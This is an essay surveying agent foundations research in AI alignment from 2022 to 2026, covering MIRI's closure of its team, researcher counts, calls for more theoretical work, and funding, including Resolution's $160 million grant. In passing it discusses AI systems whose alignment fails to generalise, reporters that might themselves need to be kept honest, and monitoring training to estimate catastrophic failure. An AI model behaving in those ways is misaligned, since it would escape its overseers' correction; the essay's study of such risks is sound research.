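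On the list, agent foundations appears by name only at DeepMind, though some of the scattered people presumably work on it too. The list was incomplete. A member of CORAL replied that CORAL also worked on alignment, and another reader was confused that MIRI was missing. Nguyen and Barnett later added a note that their original title had been "unnecessarily provocative" and that they were not confident about where to draw the line.

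The strongest objection came from a commenter who thought that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, including research on supervising AI models, on how traits such as honesty generalise to new situations, and on deliberately creating misaligned models to study them. The gap between four entries and a few hundred people comes mostly from disagreement over whether improving existing models counts as progress on superintelligence. Those who think it doesn't argue that methods for current systems provide little evidence about what will work on much more capable ones.

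The commenter agreed with Nguyen and Barnett that far more investment had gone into incremental improvements than into "indefinitely scalable methods", which should work however capable an AI becomes. The commenter also thought that machine-learning researchers and policymakers underrated foundational work. So agent foundations is still a small part of the alignment field, even under the broad estimate.

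### Leaving MIRI without leaving the field

At least one of the researchers who lost their jobs at MIRI, Demski, kept working on agent foundations. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he said he mainly expected to continue the same research. By January 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), grants and donations had covered his work for 2025 and 2026, and he was starting to raise money for 2027.

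In 2025 Demski published *Understanding Trust* and a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*. The first paper treats self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. The second drops this simplification, so any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, and the agent can only assign a probability to that happening. Demski calls this an incremental improvement, but it brings the theory closer to embedded agency, where actions that affect the agent can't be neatly separated from actions that affect everything else.

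Eisenstat published *Condensation*, a mathematical theory of concepts. Demski wrote a detailed review of it and says most of his current optimism comes from it. He hopes researchers may soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in terms that still apply when an AI changes its basic picture of the world. That would be progress on the diamond problem, in which an AI's goal stops referring to anything once the AI learns better physics.

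The 2025 survey from Arb Research also includes a paper by Scott Garrabrant and several colleagues on causality between different levels of abstraction. If he, Demski and Eisenstat all work full-time on agent foundations, including them would raise McAleese's 2025 figure from 8 to 11. McAleese left them out because he counted researchers by organisation, and they no longer belong to one.

Kosoy's case is similar, although she has kept an organisation. MIRI was one of her funders in the 2023 survey. By 2025 her money came from other sources, including the British government research agency ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute, and her programme had grown slightly. Her co-author Alex Appel was still working on it that year.

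Other people did leave agent foundations, or theory in general, many of them without losing a job. Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to the AI company Anthropic before the closure and explained the move in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2023). He kept an affiliation with MIRI and had nothing against it, but he thought its hiring bar was too high and wished it would take on more researchers. By 2025 he was leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, a job outside agent foundations.

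Barnett himself seems to be another example. The 2023 survey lists him as a former member of a small group that looked for basic insights into idealised goal-directed reasoning. The group wrote a postmortem, and by 2024 Barnett was working on MIRI's technical governance team.

Sometimes a whole programme has changed direction. In 2023, shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of competing influences rather than a single goal, was among the attempts to understand agency. The review's 2024 edition described it as "more of an empirical ML agenda". By 2025 Alex Turner, one of its originators, was at Google DeepMind, working on steering the company's Gemini models. This change would not show up in a count of alignment researchers, even though it left several fewer people trying to understand agency.

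### The attempt to build a new home

The former MIRI team could in principle have regrouped. In the comments on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, one supporter said they had spent several weeks helping its members look for fiscal sponsorship and advising them on how to form an organisation. The supporter expected this to work for most of them, but the members had not agreed on a leadership structure or a research agenda. An umbrella organisation for individual researchers seemed the most likely short-term solution. Another commenter preferred this to trying to agree on an agenda, which they thought should come later if the researchers' interests converged.

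One reply strongly agreed that the field needed an institutional home and complained that "there is still no such new home!" A commenter answered that the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) had applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but had received relatively little, and that the researchers still seemed likely to apply separately.

A personal grant can replace an established researcher's salary for a year or two, as it can for Demski, but it does much less for the field's size. Someone who lives from one grant to the next can mentor people, as Demski does, but usually can't offer them a job. An independent researcher who stops also leaves no position to fill, whereas MIRI could have hired a replacement when someone left.

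### The groups that remain

Dovetail, Altair's group, is now the largest organisation in McAleese's agent foundations category. It tries to turn the field's informal ideas into exact definitions and theorems. One of its targets is the agent structure problem, the question of whether anything that reliably behaves like an agent must have internal parts that play the role of beliefs and goals. If so, researchers could use a theorem about behaviour to work out what to look for inside an AI. In 2024 the group produced mostly explanations of existing ideas, which the 2024 survey's reviewers attributed to its being "early days". It has since run a fellowship for newer researchers.

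Kosoy's programme is based at CORAL. She wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AIs we would like to build, and that defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. The theory should then yield requirements for a training process. A 2025 CORAL paper by Appel and Kosoy proves limits on how much worse a learner will do than the best available strategy when its models describe the world only partially. This work is close to ordinary learning theory, and Arb Research lists the programme separately from agent foundations. Without CORAL, McAleese's figure for 2025 would drop from 8 to 6.

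CORAL's programme has drawn in people besides its two main researchers. Arb Research names Gergely Szücs as a third, and its list of outputs includes a paper by Marcus Ogren and Brittany Gelb's explanation of why the standard theory of rational belief is inadequate for alignment.

Orthogonal (2023), a European nonprofit, started with much more ambitious aims. It expected to make significant progress "within short timelines (months to years)" and hoped to hire other agent foundations researchers if it could afford to. Its main programme, question-answer counterfactual intervals, tries to define an AI's goal entirely in mathematics. Roughly, the goal refers to the answers a person would have given to different questions, so the AI has to work out those answers. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would then take desirable actions, and the remaining task would be to design a real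 AI that approximates that reasoner well enough. By 2025 Orthogonal had 1 FTE on McAleese's list, so the hiring does not seem to have happened.

Google DeepMind is harder to assess. Nguyen and Barnett credited it with agent foundations work but named no researchers or projects. McAleese placed all 30 of DeepMind's full-time-equivalent staff in a miscellaneous category, so his agent foundations count would exclude any such posts there. Arb Research's list of DeepMind's safety teams includes no team called agent foundations.

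The closest match on that list is the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to study what agents have an incentive to do. DeepMind funds part of this work and employs some of the people involved, including Tom Everitt and Jonathan Richens. Everitt and Richens, for example, proved that an agent that can adapt well enough to changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The result applies to agents in general, whatever they consist of, so it fits the definition of agent foundations well. The 2024 survey put the whole group, inside and outside DeepMind, at between 1 and 10 FTEs.

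Researchers outside these organisations can meet and publish at the ILIAD conferences, which cover alignment theory more broadly. Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* for the 2024 conference and *Communication & Trust* for the 2025 one. Wentworth was impressed by the people he met there. Many were making progress on problems he thinks most of the field avoids, and they wanted to talk to others doing the same. He thought more venues like this would help.

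## Who called for more theory, and what did they ask newcomers to do?

Between 2022 and 2026, several prominent alignment researchers complained publicly that too few people were working on the hardest parts of the problem. Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott specifically discussed the future of agent foundations in November 2023, but the other appeals were for work on the hard problems of alignment by any approach. One of these came from a researcher who thought agent foundations would take far too long.

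### A problem that few people were attacking

In 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen alignment plans and asked whether each would help with what he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, but its alignment will not generalise equally well. His example is again humans and birth control, and he notes that people got many of their modern abilities from culture rather than genes.

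One plan was to train AIs to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares thought this assumed the hard part was already solved, because nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at even a goal as simple as making diamond, and truth is a much more complicated target.

Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge, was to train a separate "reporter" that tells people what the main AI knows. Soares expected the reporter to stop understanding the main AI just as that AI began to think in new concepts. A reporter that did keep up would probably have gone through a sharp left turn too, and developers would then have to keep the reporter honest.

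He counted about three approaches that attacked some part of the problem, all supported by MIRI. He also included Wentworth's work on natural abstractions and perhaps the most ambitious interpretability research. He thought at least nine other approaches assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, and he forecast "death by problem not assailed".

He wanted newcomers to make more attempts, including ones he expected to fail. For example, he doubted the main hypothesis behind natural abstractions, but if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated programmes of that kind, he would start to think the odds might be good.

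In a footnote, Soares came close to offering money. He wrote that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, almost every researcher whose work he thought would help if it succeeded, as long as the work was original and substantial. This was useful to people who already had a research direction, but not to a student looking for one. Soares didn't offer supervision. He had tried to solve the problem for a few years and decided that he "wasn't all that good at it".

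One of the people he criticised, who had co-written the truthfulness work, agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems. This researcher wanted many people to spend at least a little time on them, even if they then gave up. The researcher replied that the truthfulness work was meant to leave society better prepared and to attract talented people who would not otherwise think about alignment, not to solve the hard part. The researcher could not yet see the hard part clearly, and worried that working on it directly would produce work that later turned out to miss the point.

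Stuart Armstrong had moved in the opposite direction from the one Soares wanted. After working for many years on how an AI's goals should change when its picture of the world changes, he told Soares that the key insights "do not lie in high-level philosophy, mathematics, or modelling". He had turned to experiments with image classifiers. In one benchmark, each labelled picture shows a face with a word written on it that matches the expression. The classifier is then given unlabelled pictures in which the two conflict, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and has to detect that the labels could have referred to either the word or the expression. Soares thought this was worth doing but didn't see how it would help with the sharp left turn.

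Another reader had already done the kind of theory that Soares seemed to be asking for. They had designed an agent that, with one parameter set high enough, provably would not try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and nobody could run the design in practice. The reader was baffled that almost nobody in the effective altruism community discussed it, and noted that Soares had not mentioned it either. This is only one case, but it suggests that people who answered such calls could not count on an audience.

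### Neglected, but probably too late

Soares asked for work that he did not expect anyone to finish in time. He thought that research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's, at the pace of the previous decade, would need about a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind.

The complaint and the forecast of a century are largely compatible, because the complaint was about how researchers divide their effort and the forecast assumed they would go on as before. If fifty people worked on such questions instead of three to six, one of them might find the insight needed to solve the rest. Soares called the problem "normally hard" and thought the outlook was bad mainly because so little effort went into it. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky also denied that alignment was "impossible in principle", though he thought it was too difficult for there to be a significant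 chance of anyone surviving.

The position became harder to defend in 2024. Soares's later view that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment does not fit well with "normally hard". He also treated slow progress as a reason for more people to try in 2022, but in 2024 he treated it as a reason to stop funding the work.

### Different work or different people?

Wentworth at first gave advice much like Soares's. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), he told new researchers to work on the "Hamming problems", the most important problems in their field. The name comes from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues why they weren't working on such problems. Wentworth thought this was probably his most important principle for new researchers, but expected that anyone not already convinced would have to learn it the hard way.

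By December 2024 he had stopped trying to convince the researchers he was criticising. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argued that easy work was winning because it produces visible results and because newcomers flinch away from hard problems. He said he was writing for people who already shared his diagnosis or were willing to take it as given, not for the researchers he was criticising, and he apologised to those researchers for treating them like children.

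Wentworth asked these readers to recruit different people. The field drew heavily on effective altruism clubs at universities, and he thought most of their members lacked the technical skill to make progress on the core problems. He wanted people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. His model was the crowd at the ILIAD conference, but he added that he did not mean only theorists could make progress.

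Wentworth offered no money, posts or supervision. An ordinary science student who found his essay convincing would mainly have learned that Wentworth hoped to attract a different kind of person.

Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but felt "ambivalent" about the conference being pulled into what he called an "alignment culture war". He thought theoretical programmes in alignment were neglected, tractable and possibly crucial. But he admired much of the mainstream work he thought Wentworth was dismissing, including research on debate and attempts to find meaningful features inside neural networks. He added that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might not be deep science but probably influenced policy far more than a long conceptual essay.

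He also had a practical worry that if theorists insulted everyone else, it would become even harder to win support for agent foundations. He quoted a colleague, Adam Shai, who thought that people who reject the mainstream approach have to show they can do better, and warned them against settling into the role of the outsider "who makes no real progress".

Some participants in the discussion defended Wentworth. One agreed that empirical work was valuable but argued that an extra researcher could now do much more good in theory, which was far more neglected. Another asked what people were supposed to do after explaining the major obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers and watching nearly all of them carry on as before, and whether the advice was just to "be less snooty".

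When readers reviewed the essay about a year later, the reviewer who had complained that it made alignment sound dead gave it minus four points. This reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was researchers sensibly prioritising problems they could solve, and said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. A second reviewer objected to "armchair psychologizing" about opponents and found the proposal to recruit smarter people uninteresting.

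A third reviewer gave it plus four points, praising the accounts of streetlighting and flinching and agreeing that the recruitment pipeline was a problem. But the reviewer disagreed with Wentworth about how good research happens. The reviewer thought people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without constantly asking whether it solves the main problem. That is a better argument for pure theory than Wentworth's own, since mathematicians often work this way.

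Another reader questioned the remedy, saying they knew extremely smart people who were probably very good at hard problems but had not thought much about which solutions would help with superintelligence. If that is the more common failure, physicists could drift towards irrelevant problems as easily as anyone else. Wentworth had told researchers who felt he had treated them unfairly to take their arguments to other posts. The same reader offered to talk at length with any of them.

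### Advice with a warning attached

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2025) is written for people who want to work on these problems. Benson-Tilsen had spent about a decade on them himself and had mentored others. He began by discouraging newcomers, because he thought it was more important to stop research that makes AI more capable, and that enhancing human intelligence was a better investment than alignment research. He also told readers who mainly wanted a job to look for a different guide.

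He also said that outsiders find it hard to recognise progress on the most important problems, so people who work on them can expect less funding and mentorship and fewer positions and collaborators. He told readers to keep the option of leaving where they could, and not to feel bad if they decided the sacrifices were too great. He thought it was much healthier to decline the work honestly than to take a loosely related job and pretend that it addressed the hard parts.

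For those who still wanted to try, the main exercise was a game called Builder/Breaker. The researcher proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. Benson-Tilsen recommended complete designs because someone who studies one component may push the difficulty into another without noticing. He wanted people to play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and to draw broad lessons from each failure. For example, if a proposal failed because it left something out, he wanted them to ask whether every successful proposal would need that thing, then try to refute their own answer.

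He recommended Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and little else. He wrote that no list of the right problems exists because the field never managed to state them properly, so a newcomer would have to define the problems as well as solve them.

Benson-Tilsen warned that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will also be searching where it is easiest to look. When a reader asked what proper alignment research would look like, he compared the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likened most current alignment research to drawing nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye. He was not calling for agent foundations, most of which he compared to "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy and eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. He said the Greeks would need another approach to get there within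 a century, and he didn't know of anyone who had found the equivalent for alignment.

One reader wanted him to debate this with a more hopeful agent foundations researcher. He was willing, but he wasn't sure they would disagree. He suspected many agent foundations researchers would say their work was a natural next step and could take a very long time. He also admitted his belief in a better approach was basically a guess about method, which would make a debate difficult.

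The warnings did not put everyone off. One commenter wrote that seeing the problem described as hard in this particular way made them excited to contribute. Benson-Tilsen seems to have been looking for readers like that, but one comment is little evidence of how many people went on to do the work.

### Theory for neural networks

Not everyone who shared the complaint favored agent foundations. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people making machine learning more capable, and argued that barely anyone was tackling the core difficulties. But its author was "really, really skeptical" that abstract work on decision theory would solve them, and expected alignment to be a machine-learning problem.

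Paul Christiano's position is closer to this than to MIRI's. He heads ARC and used to lead alignment at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. He was the commenter who told Nguyen and Barnett in the June 2026 discussion of *PSA* that a few hundred people did direct alignment work. Another participant credits him by name, and a follow-up comment about ARC quotes Christiano's old essay on prosaic AI as "me from 10 years ago".

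Near the end of a long comment that mostly defended incremental research, he wrote that machine-learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists were "predictably underrating more scalable and foundational work". He favored investing in foundations as well because other methods might break down during an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly improve AI, or might never work particularly well.

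He did not mention agent foundations. His example of promising work on the conceptual difficulties was ARC, so he was partly recommending his own organisation. When someone suggested that theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to connect to language models, the follow-up comment explained that ARC's methods were meant to apply to them. So he meant "foundational work" to include at least theory about neural networks, but his comment does not make clear whether he would include tiling or embedded agency.

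Christiano was not addressing newcomers in particular, and he did not offer them anything. He may also think little time is left. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November 2026, he sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. On that view, a newcomer's theory would have to produce results very quickly or give the AIs something to build on.

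### What could a persuaded reader do next?

| Call | Audience | What it asked for | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | Alignment researchers and people entering the field | More attempts at the hard problem, by any method | MIRI funding for people already doing original work on it |
| *The Field of AI Alignment*, 2024 | People who already accepted its diagnosis | Recruits with the skills of a physics postdoc, in a separate community | No money, posts or supervision |
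| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | People who wanted to solve the core problem, whether or not it led to a job | Independent thinking about minds, with repeated attempts to break alignment proposals | A working method and a short reading list |
| Christiano's comment on *PSA*, 2026 | Nguyen, Barnett and their readers | More foundational and scalable work alongside incremental work | No money, posts or supervision |

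A researcher who agreed with Soares in 2022 could ask MIRI for money if they already had an original idea, but otherwise they would have had to develop one on their own first. The offer also became much less useful after June 2024, when MIRI stopped supporting its own agent foundations team.

Wentworth's essay was most useful to organisers, who could recruit in physics departments or start new venues. A physicist convinced by it could go to the next ILIAD conference and meet people working on the same problems. An undergraduate could only begin years of technical study. Wentworth had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace that study.

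Readers persuaded by Benson-Tilsen could start the same day, at no cost, by choosing an alignment proposal and trying to break it. They would then have to find their own income and feedback, as he had warned. They could also take his opening advice and work on slowing AI down instead.

Christiano's readers had the clearest technical path, although he did not point them to it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes to align a powerful AI. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms inside the model, and use that structure to improve an estimator, a procedure for working out how the model behaves from its internal workings instead of by running it on many examples. The estimator would then calculate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to reduce that probability. Unlike ordinary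 testing, this would not require anyone to see a catastrophic failure first, even in a test.

Winer writes that this approach has produced many concrete technical problems in the past 15 months or so. A mathematician can work on these without first deciding what an agent is. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute similarly asks theorists for mathematical ways to predict when a model that did well in training will act unsafely in a new setting.

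By 2026 researchers could also publish such work in the Alignment Journal, which takes papers on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. It pays its reviewers and prints a summary of the reviews with each paper. Kosoy is on its senior editorial board, and Christiano and Marcus Hutter are on its advisory board, so agent foundations researchers should find editors who understand their papers. But a journal can't train researchers or fund their work. For newcomers who wanted to work on agent foundations in particular, the closest thing to an entry point was Dovetail's fellowship, which neither Benson-Tilsen nor Christiano mentioned.

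## Was money the constraint?

The claim that agent foundations shrank for lack of money could mean that nobody had the money, that funders spent it on other research, or that funders offered it and few suitable people took it. MIRI's accounts show that it could have afforded to keep its team. Other funders also had money, but it reached the researchers who left MIRI slowly and one at a time until a new organisation hired several of them in 2026. Before MIRI closed the team, it sometimes had more trouble finding people to fund than finding the money.

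### MIRI could afford the team

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and the team's closure in 2024 because it didn't need one. It expected to end that year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

A few large gifts made this possible. MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7.7 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reported $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and another $4.38 million from Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. The investor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year for four years and the remaining $5.6 million or so in 2025, which was about six months after the team left.

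In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 a year for each. At that rate, $5.6 million would pay ten researchers for between one and a half and just over two years. Salaries have risen since 2016, so the money would probably last less time than that, but still a substantial period for a team of theorists.

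MIRI's finances looked a little worse when it made the decision than at the end of the year. It had expected to fall below two years of reserves during 2024, but avoided this because markets did well and it spent less than planned. It was also hiring for communications and governance, so a theorist's salary would have competed with those posts. But MIRI chose to spend the money on those posts, and its leaders had already lost hope in the research. Its spending then rose from a projected $5.6 million in 2024 to about $7.1 million in 2025, according to MIRI (2025).

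It also seems unlikely that MIRI dropped the team to please donors. At the end of 2024, it said its new work might be either easier or harder to fund. Its next fundraiser, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. Small donors gave $1.8 million of this, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on extinction risks, matched $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million only after the fundraiser.

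### What the largest funder thought of the research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It decided to give $500,000 for one year and published a long explanation, because it had found MIRI's work unusually hard to assess.

MIRI had chosen five recent results for the review, all from its agent foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

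Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together amounted to roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't believe solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This objection is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2016 because deep learning has advanced so much since then.

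The review had weaknesses, most of which Open Philanthropy pointed out itself. No outsider reviewed logical induction, probably the most important of the five results, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, so the sample did not represent MIRI's whole record. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

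It gave the $500,000 partly because it might be wrong about the research. Traditional funders were less likely to support this research than most other work it could fund, so its money could make a large difference if the research turned out better than it looked. It also wanted more people to work on AI risk and try a wider range of approaches.

Open Philanthropy soon approved a larger grant to MIRI, of $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That was $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million it had turned down. It made the grant largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

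Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists another $2.65 million over two years, and the $7.7 million grant followed in 2020. By then a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, though Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) notes that Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The four grants total about $14.6 million. Other funders gave much less in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected.

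Only one of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI, the one from 2016, was specifically for agent foundations, and even that was partly for a newer machine-learning agenda, according to MIRI (2016). The others were for general support, so MIRI could decide how to divide them. From 2017 it put much of its effort into the engineering programme that later failed. Open Philanthropy's doubts may therefore have left agent foundations with four to six fewer posts for about a year. After that, the team's size depended more on MIRI's own priorities.

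MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy roughly how much money it could use. Soares said that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and the other staff MIRI needed. Any further money would go into prizes for solving open technical problems. MIRI spent well over $4 million every year from 2019 to 2023 but did not build a larger agent foundations team.

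Judging by Soares's offer of funding in 2022, MIRI had more money at the time than people it wanted to fund. If Hubinger was right that MIRI's hiring bar was too high, its own standards partly caused the shortage of suitable people.

### Looking for money after the closure

When the team closed, its members lost their salaries, while MIRI kept the reserves it had built up from donations during its years as a research organisation. A little over a month later, Demski had not secured any funding. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he was mostly taking a break from worrying about it, for his own sanity, and going back to research.

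He also opened a Patreon account, where supporters pay a fixed sum monthly. He didn't expect it to become his main income, but he liked the idea of people paying for work they already valued, because he wouldn't have to keep justifying it in grant applications. At first, his highest tier was $50 a month. Readers told him to ask for more, and one pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. Somebody promptly signed up for a new $500 tier. Another reader suggested a $10,000 tier, which they described as a full alignment researcher's salary.

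The grants and donations that Demski eventually found show that funders had not ruled out paying for his kind of research.

The field network AFFINE had applied to SFF jointly for several former MIRI researchers. It is hard to say how severe a rejection the small grant was without knowing how much AFFINE asked for. The former team was still unorganised at the time, so SFF could not have been judging a finished plan for a new institute.

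Alignment groups doing other kinds of research could raise much larger sums. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit outside agent foundations, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. Its main supporters included SFF, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. It appears that in 2024 and 2025 funders had plenty of money for alignment, and that agent foundations researchers got some of it as individuals but had no large organisation to receive it.

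### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, became another possible source of money for independent researchers. Its Alignment Project typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, and may add computing power and expert advice. A £50,000 grant might support one researcher for part of a year, and £1 million could pay a small team for longer.

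The fund is worth more than £27 million. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total and enough to pay for at least five projects of the largest size or over a hundred of the smallest. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company has no influence over which projects the institute selects. OpenAI's money lets the institute fund more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed.

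OpenAI's argument for the gift is close to the usual case for agent foundations. Progress towards human-level AI might depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so somebody should do research that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. OpenAI specifically wanted conceptual and foundational work that did not fit any one company's plans.

OpenAI's list of example topics includes computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, but not agent foundations. Some agent foundations questions could fit under game theory or economic theory, and the institute has already funded Kosoy's learning-theoretic work. These are established academic subjects with plenty of qualified reviewers, which probably helps. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had trouble finding an outside reviewer for one of MIRI's five results. Reviewers may still be hard to find for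 questions that belong to no existing subject.

### Resolution and its $160 million

In June 2026, members of the team that ran the Alignment Project and researchers from Timaeus founded Sequent, which soon became Resolution, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley. It hopes to reach 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would be several times the size of the whole agent foundations field in McAleese's count.

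Resolution's founders argue that AI companies mostly find problems by experiment and then fix them, so they cannot know in advance when a method will fail. Resolution wants stronger reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in training will still behave well when it has more power and nobody can check all its work. Those reasons could come from a better scientific account of how neural networks learn, or from a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then bring actual training methods as close to those assumptions as it can. It does not expect to prove it for real neural networks.

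The launch plan lists five research areas:

- Scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, for example through debate.
- Learning theory, including the singular learning theory that Timaeus works on.
- Heuristic arguments, ARC's approach to estimating what a model will do from its internal structure.
- Game theory, which includes agent foundations.
- Personas, the clusters of related character traits that models pick up in training.

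Resolution expects any one of these bets to fail, but thinks they can help one another. For instance, debate might have an equilibrium (a stable outcome) in which both AIs argue honestly, but that is useful only if ordinary training reaches it. Learning theory could help show whether it does.

The plan also depends on automation. Since late 2025, AI models have been good enough at programming to run many experiments by themselves. They have also begun to produce real mathematics. Resolution cites the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If models can produce research very quickly, people need a way to throw out the mistakes. Theory gives them one, because they can try to prove an idea as well as test it in experiments.

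Reed (2026), summarising an interview with Resolution's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, lists jobs that models could take over: suggesting conjectures, looking for counterexamples, running numerical experiments and checking proofs. People would mainly be left to choose definitions and decide which questions matter. Resolution admits that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models are still worse at it than the best researchers. Agent foundations needs good definitions above almost all else, so it may benefit less from this automation than fields with well-stated problems.

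Resolution first planned to raise $100–150 million. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far. Of that, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. According to Resolution, the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. The unconditional part would cover 19 years of MIRI's spending at its 2024 level. The full grant is about eleven times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020.

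### How much of this can reach agent foundations?

The launch plan covers agent foundations only briefly, as one of three topics under game theory and as an example of an ambitious programme whose ideas might improve existing language models. Resolution's announcements do not give each area's share of the grant.

Some of the money has nevertheless reached the field. By early September 2026, Gillen had announced a five-person group in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Its members are Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and they intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, to which three of them had belonged. One project builds on Eisenstat's theory of concepts, another builds on Demski's work on trust, and a third looks for better foundations for game theory. The team planned to hire more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers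 later.

Resolution's salaries give some idea of what this costs. Its advertisement for posts in a related team, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, offers $236,000 to $930,000 a year. Strong researchers who can run a well-defined project would normally start at $236,000 or $346,000, and someone who can lead a larger, less defined area would start at about $451,000. Even the lowest salary is almost twice the $10,000 a month ($120,000 a year) that Demski's reader had suggested.

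If the five members of the agent foundations team are on the same pay scale and each earn between $346,000 and $670,000, their salaries total $1.7 million to $3.4 million a year. That is at most about 3% of the unconditional grant, but more than the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy refused MIRI in 2016.

So the same funder is now probably paying for agent foundations research on a scale it once rejected. This doesn't mean Coefficient Giving has changed its mind, because it approved a grant for a broad set of projects before Gillen announced his team, and it let Resolution choose among them. Resolution's research directors also have a lot of freedom over whom they hire and what their teams study.

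The five new posts would raise McAleese's 2025 count from 8 FTEs to 13, if the other groups have stayed the same size. But the field has gained fewer than five people, because Demski, for one, was already doing this research on grants. McAleese's method would probably leave out the team, since most of Resolution works on other things.

Resolution plans to pass part of its grant on to outside researchers, and other agent foundations groups could apply for that money. Resolution calls this budget "small" and gives no figure. The budget also has to cover other alignment research and shared services for the community, so groups like Dovetail or CORAL can't count on much from it.

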